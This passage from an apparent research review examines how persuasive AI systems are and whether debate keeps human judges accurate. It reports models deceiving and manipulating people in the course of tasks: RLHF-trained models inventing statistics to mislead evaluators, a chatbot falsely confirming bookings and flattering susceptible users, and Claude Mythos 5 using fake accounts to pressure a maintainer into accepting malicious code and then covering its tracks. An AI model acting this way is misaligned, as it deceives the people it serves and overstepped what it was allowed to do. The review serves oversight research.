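The last row of the table is evidence that false claims did not make the models more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg's team found no evidence that making more false ones increased persuasion. Models probably make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims quickly, as a person would. That is slightly reassuring about the models, but it helps listeners very little, because a false claim seems to persuade them about as well as a true one.

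The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Models in this setup made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Each conversation therefore contained about 16 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

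Unlike training for persuasion, increasing size improved both persuasiveness and accuracy among open models that had received the same training in conversation. This pattern did not reliably hold among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a far smaller open model and around 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

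### Contests with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled people, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with either a person or an AI system, and the researchers did not tell them which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all had instructions to provide information.

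The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in each skilled group. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
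|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited adults | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's advantage over human persuaders held for all ten policies. Even the most persuasive person's estimated effect was four points below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the different groups of human persuaders. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the subject and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This matters for oversight because judges need help most on subjects they know little about.

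In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, conversations with canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and conversations with the AI system raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

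This was a useful check, because earlier research had found that the models best at changing opinions were not necessarily best at getting people to act. The researchers told the AI system to explain what a donation achieves, but it is hard to say whether those explanations were what worked. Afterwards, people rated the AI system above the canvassers on all seven methods of persuasion the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and getting people to commit step by step. Hackenburg and co-authors point out that people who have been convinced may give high ratings to everything.

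### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The researchers next tried to close the gap. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their average effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. AI still led by 4.1 points.

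The AI system lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had been writing 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, the AI did about as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

This makes it unlikely that the AI systems had a subtle skill at handling people that would work in any format. A phrase or tone that was enough to win people over should have fitted into 50 words. The limit also lowered people's ratings of the AI's information the most. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by about half as much.

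The test doesn't show that people were weighing the evidence, however, because the limit changed several things at once. The AI system made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. It wrote fewer words, and people waited about a minute and a half between messages, which gave them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better:

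- Each claim adds a little weight to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to that person.
- People take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

The first two describe persuasion by reasons, while the last describes persuasion by the number of facts, as in the Bali example. All three would produce the same results in this experiment, and the ratings can't distinguish them either, because a person impressed by quantity would also say the arguments were strong.

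The number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The coached debaters had increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of between four and five. The slowed AI system made about 12 and only tied them. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their points better or because people found them more human.

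Accuracy is a more direct test of whether people were checking the evidence against what they knew. Apparently they weren't, because true claims persuaded them no more than false ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. False claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. People's suspicion that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how often the partner's claims were false (*r* = 0.05).

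This evidence suggests that AI systems persuade mainly by offering what look like good reasons, and that people respond to them without being able to tell which are sound. This is ordinary persuasion when the claims are true and deception when they are false, even if the error was unintentional. These conversations show little sign of influence that bypasses reasoning, apart from the possible effect of sheer volume.

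People may also make it easy for AI to persuade them by not arguing back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many thought arguing was pointless because an AI either has no real opinion or has one that won't change. A judge with the same attitude would leave weak arguments unchallenged. Debate partly compensates for this, because the opponent has a reason to object even when the judge doesn't bother.

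### Why earlier comparisons found no difference

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that could easily be chance. The results varied widely, with AI more persuasive than people in some comparisons and less persuasive in others.

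The comparisons mostly tested older systems on a different kind of task. Hölbling and co-authors included research available by May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. A person writing a single message can take as long as they like, so an AI system gains nothing from being fast. In a live conversation, it can answer an objection at once with several paragraphs of evidence. The tie between slowed AI and coached debaters fits this explanation well. Without its advantage in speed and volume, AI performs about as well as skilled people, as it did in many of the earlier comparisons.

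Other experiments also suggest that conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking with the model moved them by another 3.6. Single messages also seem to gain less from larger models. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that each increase in size added less than the one before. But Argyle and co-authors found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, so conversation does not guarantee greater persuasion.

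The explanation is plausible but unproven. When Hölbling and colleagues examined the type of model, the format and the subject separately, none had a significant effect. Together, the three explained 82% of the differences between results, but with only 12 results, a good fit is easy to get by chance. The 2026 experiments don't settle the question because they combined newer models, live conversation and an effective instruction.

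### From paid volunteers to everyone else

Tadepalli looked for signs that AI had changed public opinion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. One might have expected some if AI systems can beat world-champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, did badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert uses of its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

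Some of this evidence is weak. Advertisements made with AI are one-way messages, so they lack what made AI persuasive in the experiments. Polls have too many sources of error to reveal a shift of a fraction of a point. The campaign that tried chatbots is a better test, but only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if all of them had moved by 13 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

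Attention also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 by traditional methods. Writing the messages costs almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Linch is similarly cautious about the laboratory results. People in the donation experiment gave away fractions of a pound, and they might be much harder to persuade with their own savings at stake. Linch also reports less adoption than one would expect in fields that depend on persuasion. People in those fields have taken up language models about as quickly as other office workers, while software engineers, whose work AI does well, have taken them up much faster. Linch acknowledges that most researchers who run such experiments would give the laboratory results more weight and rate current AI as more persuasive.

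One reply to the sceptics is that the effects can outlast the experiment. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. Because some of the AI's effect lasted, it is unlikely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But about 85% of the effect had gone, and in the donation experiment no effect was detectable after four and a half months. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which is more relevant to an assistant that people use every day.

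Another reply comes from a covert experiment on Reddit, where researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post under false identities in a forum for people who want others to challenge their views. Linch reports that its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Paid raters in OpenAI's own tests had placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would also lie. Laboratory experiments have to follow ethical rules, so they may underestimate how persuasive the same models can be.

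The forum users had asked for arguments and were ready to read them, much like a judge and unlike most voters. But a judge would have two protections that the users lacked. Both debaters are openly AI systems, so neither can pose as a victim or a counsellor, and one of them has a strong incentive to expose the other's lies.

### Claims that an opponent can check

Current AI persuades mostly through factual claims, which is good news for the capability band. An opponent can check a claim, quote it and show the judge where it is wrong, which isn't possible with a vague feeling of trust. Evidence can also move people towards the truth. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

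The fall in accuracy is evidence against the band. A judge who can't tell true claims from false ones relies entirely on the opponent to do so, and the opponent has more to check when a debater makes more claims. In the most persuasive group of conversations from 2025, an opponent would have had to find six or seven false claims among 22, then explain each one to the judge. Refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it, so if both sides have the same number of words, a debater could win by making more false claims than its opponent has room to answer.

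Short messages would help with this. The limit on length and speed cut the number of claims the AI made by about two thirds, but it also made people think they had learned less, so it may well raise both the lower and upper edges of the band.

General warnings are a poor substitute for checking particular claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to a chatbot that corrected a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so a warning alone would not have protected people from a misleading chatbot. Because this chatbot was correcting mistakes, the warning also left people further from the truth than they would otherwise have been. A debater could exploit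 the same reaction by accusing an honest opponent of bias.

The way models become more persuasive matters as much as how fast they do. When models grew larger with the same training, they became both more persuasive and more accurate, which is what the band requires. When researchers selected replies for persuasiveness, persuasion rose and accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, but the selection was mild, since researchers chose from a dozen or so replies at each turn. Training a model directly on a judge's approval can apply far more pressure.

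None of these experiments can locate the edges of the band, because most political positions have no agreed right answer. They show that people changed their minds and that some of the evidence they heard was false, but not how often people came to believe something false that they would otherwise have rejected. Measuring that requires questions with known answers.

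## What a system learns when it is rewarded for convincing a judge

On questions with known answers, a system can win more approval in two ways. It can be right more often, or it can make its wrong answers harder to reject. When there is no opponent to object, training rewards both. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *a* the judge's chance of accepting a right answer, and *b* the judge's chance of accepting a wrong one. The system's approval rate is then

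*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose the system is right half the time, and the judge accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 55%. If the system starts being right 60% of the time, approval rises by three points. If it instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 50% of them, approval rises by five. The gain from being right more often is proportional to the difference between the judge's two acceptance rates, which measures how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the judge can't tell them apart, being right more often doesn't raise approval at all.

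A system also tends to learn first whatever is easier to find. If it can't yet solve a problem, it may have to improve in many ways at once before it gets one more answer right, but it can add a confident tone or an invented statistic in only a few words.

Because people can't judge every answer, developers usually train the system against a reward model, a program that imitates people's judgements. If the system exploits a flaw in the reward model, people will notice that the answers are bad unless they share the flaw, in which case the system learns to mislead them too.

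### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to real people when nobody intends it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

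Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The other was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training.

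| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. In one reading condition, the evaluators did worse than chance. On the reading questions, training made wrong answers more convincing to a greater degree than it did right ones. About half of the answers were right, so equal increases would have left the evaluators' error rate unchanged, but it rose.

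Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes when judging the trained model, as did more than 70% of the reading evaluators.

The reading model had invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense or supported the other answer. After training, it invented more authoritative statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued more consistently for its answer. The programming model got better at passing the tests that people thought of. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the model's program from before training passed 58.3%.

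When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward, not the training method.

### What the models could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems with it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The experiment's code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The system could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could hardly have identified a correct answer, so the argument was almost the only thing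 the system could improve. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and argued for it.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that had room for them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model but hid the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

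The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

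That version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, so shortened inputs are realistic. They hid the passages from the reward model because real people with little time can't check a long article either.

The second point is fair, since people who supervise a superhuman system will also be missing facts. But the system would have those facts. In Wen's experiment, neither the system nor the reward model had the full passage, and in the corrected version both did. Oversight by argument is for cases where the system has read the passage and the judge hasn't. Neither experiment tested that, though experiments on consultancy come closer.

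Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the errors of their more accurate model were more convincing. A model could become more accurate while its remaining errors became more convincing. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in their experiment, while the acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in Wen's. Out of 100 answers, the judge would accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24. An ordinary user would be slightly better off, but a supervisor looking for one dangerous error would be worse off, because the judge would be more likely to accept any given error.

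The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but the programming results have held up somewhat better. Nobody in this dispute denies that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call that "clearly true" and say it has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Picking out the susceptible users

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier worked on an experiment about that kind of feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the situations at the start, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

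- When a booking failed, users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use, it learned to encourage them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

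In these tests every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having most users prefer good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Targeting the 2% won their approval without losing that of the other 98%, who would have disapproved if it had encouraged them too. The chatbot identified the susceptible users from their background descriptions, and it still learned to target them when those descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

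Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making one, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It had learned behaviour that satisfied both the original judge and the filter, which had effectively become a second judge.

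The main weakness of this experiment is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, especially in the conversations about smoking and similar choices, where users who took the harmful option had a good experience and so gave higher ratings. They argue that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to teach a chatbot the same behavior. That seems plausible for flattery and false reassurance, but we probably can't infer much about real training from how quickly the chatbot learned.

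Paid evaluators are harder to target than users, because a system normally knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge its answer. It can learn only what works on evaluators in general. A debate judge who stays silent has the same protection. Asking questions may help the honest side, but the debaters can also learn something about the judge from them.

### Deception, flattery and padding

Most of what these models learned was deception. They invented statistics, quoted selectively, falsely confirmed bookings and left out health warnings, so people drew reasonable conclusions from misleading evidence. Evaluators did the same with the programs that passed only simple tests because, like the players in Dezfouli's game, they saw an unrepresentative sample.

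The hard-to-read programs are more difficult to classify. They contain no false claim, but they take so much effort to read that evaluators ran tests instead. Wearing a judge down is non-rational influence, but here it worked only because the programs also passed the judge's tests, so it made the deception easier rather than replacing it.

Flattery is the clearest case of non-rational influence. Agreeing with somebody's extreme opinions pleases them without giving them any reason to think an answer is good. Williams's chatbot learned to do this without being told to, although the approval it was trained on came from simulated users who responded well to agreement.

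There is less direct evidence that real people's approval has the same effect. Earlier research cited by Williams and colleagues found that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, and that training on human feedback may contribute to this. Williams's team consider it unclear how much comes from that training and how much from the text that models learn from beforehand. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others, which used a reward model based on people's votes for answers on the website Stack Exchange. Training made the answers longer and worse. The unrequested length may have worked like the sixty facts about Bali. But Wen's team classify this as a failure that did not mislead people, because it exploited the reward model.

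Flattery and padding are therefore the forms of non-rational influence most likely to emerge from training on human approval. None of this evidence shows that training on real people's approval taught a model to get wrong answers accepted through flattery alone or padding alone. Both are also easy for an opponent to point out, unlike the instant attack Dai worried about.

Models needed very little ability to deceive their judges. Wen's models had 7 billion parameters and Williams's main model had 8 billion, both small even for 2024. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion. *D*, the ability at which deception succeeds too often, may be far below human level when the judge has no help.

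### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 put social pressure on a real person whose approval it needed. Mythos 5 was one of several models that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had asked to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told the maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos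 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The maintainer refused to accept the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

The conditions were unusual because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Models took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

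The fake accounts were deceptive because they gave the maintainer false evidence that other people supported the change. They also exerted non-rational influence by making it more uncomfortable to refuse. The complaint about fairness worked mainly through such discomfort.

There is no evidence that Mythos 5 learned these tactics by being rewarded for a judge's approval. UK AISI describe the deception as a by-product of pursuing a hard task, and say nobody had instructed the model to deceive. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage such tactics, and so could the many descriptions of human hackers in models' training text. The incident doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

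UK AISI later replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Williams's chatbot had shown a comparable pattern when the researchers let it write out its reasoning, almost always justifying harmful advice as good for the user.

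XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the replays, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested.

The incident shows that a current system will use social pressure to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that the system is good at it. The maintainer was much like the judge in consultancy, with nobody assigned to argue against the change, and still rejected it. One refusal is little evidence of how other people would have responded. UK AISI say that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

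## Does an opponent keep judges accurate as debaters grow stronger?

An opposing debater is supposed to supply that vigilance. If the hypothesis behind debate is right, judges should become more accurate as both debaters grow stronger, up to the top of the capability band. Researchers have tested this by having debaters of different strengths argue about questions with known answers.

### Stories the judge cannot read

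In the usual design, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. Most experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, and many use only the questions about science-fiction stories. One debater defends the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge reads their arguments and any passages they quote. Software marks the genuine quotations so the judge can disregard invented ones. General knowledge doesn't help the judge much because the stories are fiction.

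The main comparison is with consultancy. The researchers pick the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. Some experiments also include "naive" judges, who see only the question and the two answers.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used this design with hired university debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, judges did equally well after debate and consultancy.

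Michael and colleagues expected greater skill to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, based on the mistakes their judges made. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found, and in a third, the judge had stopped the debate before anyone could answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilful consultant would do more often. But the researchers had compared only two levels of skill, people and GPT-4, and they added the consultancies and AI debaters partway through, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

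### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested 20 debaters of many skill levels. They made the debaters from four language models, mostly by best-of-n sampling, in which another model picks the most persuasive of several drafts. The debaters then played a tournament, which rated each one on the Elo scale used in chess.

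Let *C* be a debater's rating when it defends right answers and *W* its rating when it defends wrong ones. When two copies of the same debater meet, the judge's expected accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *C*)/400)).

If a debater becomes 100 points better at defending both right and wrong answers, the judge's accuracy stays the same. It rises only if the debater improves more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Khan's team found that debaters with higher overall ratings did have a larger gap between *C* and *W*, and their judges were more accurate. If stronger debaters approached the upper edge of the band, the gap would start to shrink.

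The most persuasive debaters used GPT-4-Turbo and chose the best of 16 drafts. With them, judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Judges | Naive | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

By the formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points in favour of the truth.

Some of that gap may exist because developers train commercial models to be truthful, which could handicap a model that has to defend a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, although their arguments for the other side were sometimes more elaborate and of higher quality. Training a model to win debates might remove the handicap, and the advantage of truth would then shrink even if lies were no harder to refute.

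Khan's team found the opposite trend in consultancy, where judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. The team's model judge exaggerated this effect. It agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge that agrees with it 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues add that the link between skill and accuracy in Khan's debates was ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4.

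### Training for debate

Picking the best of several drafts does not change the model that wrote them, but training does. Anthropic described an early attempt at training debaters in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The plan was to train a judge extensively on questions with known answers, then have a model improve by debating copies of itself. According to Arnesen's team, this training did not significantly raise judges' accuracy, and the team tried again with a different method.

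Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to win debates about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. They rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Before this training, the model won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, and afterwards it won 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in the same way persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

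After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

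This is encouraging, but the debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Arnesen's team compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Cases for both answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Cases for both answers, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

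Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Judges were just as accurate in single-round debates, where neither side could reply, as in two-round debates. Protection against manipulation depends on the opponent noticing and exposing tricks, so an experiment in which refutation hardly mattered is weak evidence that debate provides it.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text from the judge is also an imperfect way to simulate debaters with greater ability. The debaters in these experiments know more than the judge only because they have read the story, and one genuine quotation can close that gap. A superhuman mathematician could show the judge an entire proof, and the judge would still be unable to follow it. These experiments may therefore overstate how well debate works, because some of the judge's improvement comes from seeing more of the story.

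In 2024, Zachary Kenton and co-authors had weak models judge debates between stronger ones on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, programming and logic. Their results on reading comprehension resembled Khan's, but Arnesen's team note that the pattern did not carry over to the other tasks. On those tasks, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

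*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, average how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones.

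| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

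Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarized the disagreement instead. Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, the error that matters most for oversight. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

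The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, as the hypothesis predicts. But with only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability or the type of task. A stronger critic also helps only if its objections are honest, and nobody had trained these critics to win.

### People judging without a hidden text

The largest recent experiment with human judges also hid no information from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, and fell from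 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a consultant.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The group had about 90 people, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, and the final accuracy is not clearly better than chance. The group also started below 50%, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean.

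The contrast with the 88% in Khan's experiment is striking because Opus 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo. But Khan's team trained its judges and kept 21 of 30, while each of Carro's judges saw a single debate. Khan's judges could also rely on genuine quotations, whereas Carro's had to decide which model to believe. Stronger debaters evidently don't guarantee accurate judges when the judges have no reliable evidence to check.

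Groups did somewhat better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into confidence-weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped indicate which judges were right. Among those at least 85% confident after a debate, three quarters were right. Developers could use confidence to decide which verdicts to train on, though this would leave most of them out.

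The order of speeches can matter more than the quality of the case. In the experiment with detective stories, Liu and colleagues found that people named the right culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That 22-point difference is more than twice the effect of the rhetorical tactics they set out to test. Developers can randomize the order so that neither side gains on average, but some individual verdicts will still be wrong.

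Weaker models are an even less dependable substitute for human judges. In Carro's experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave model judges a false belief about the general topic, debate corrected some slightly and made others worse.

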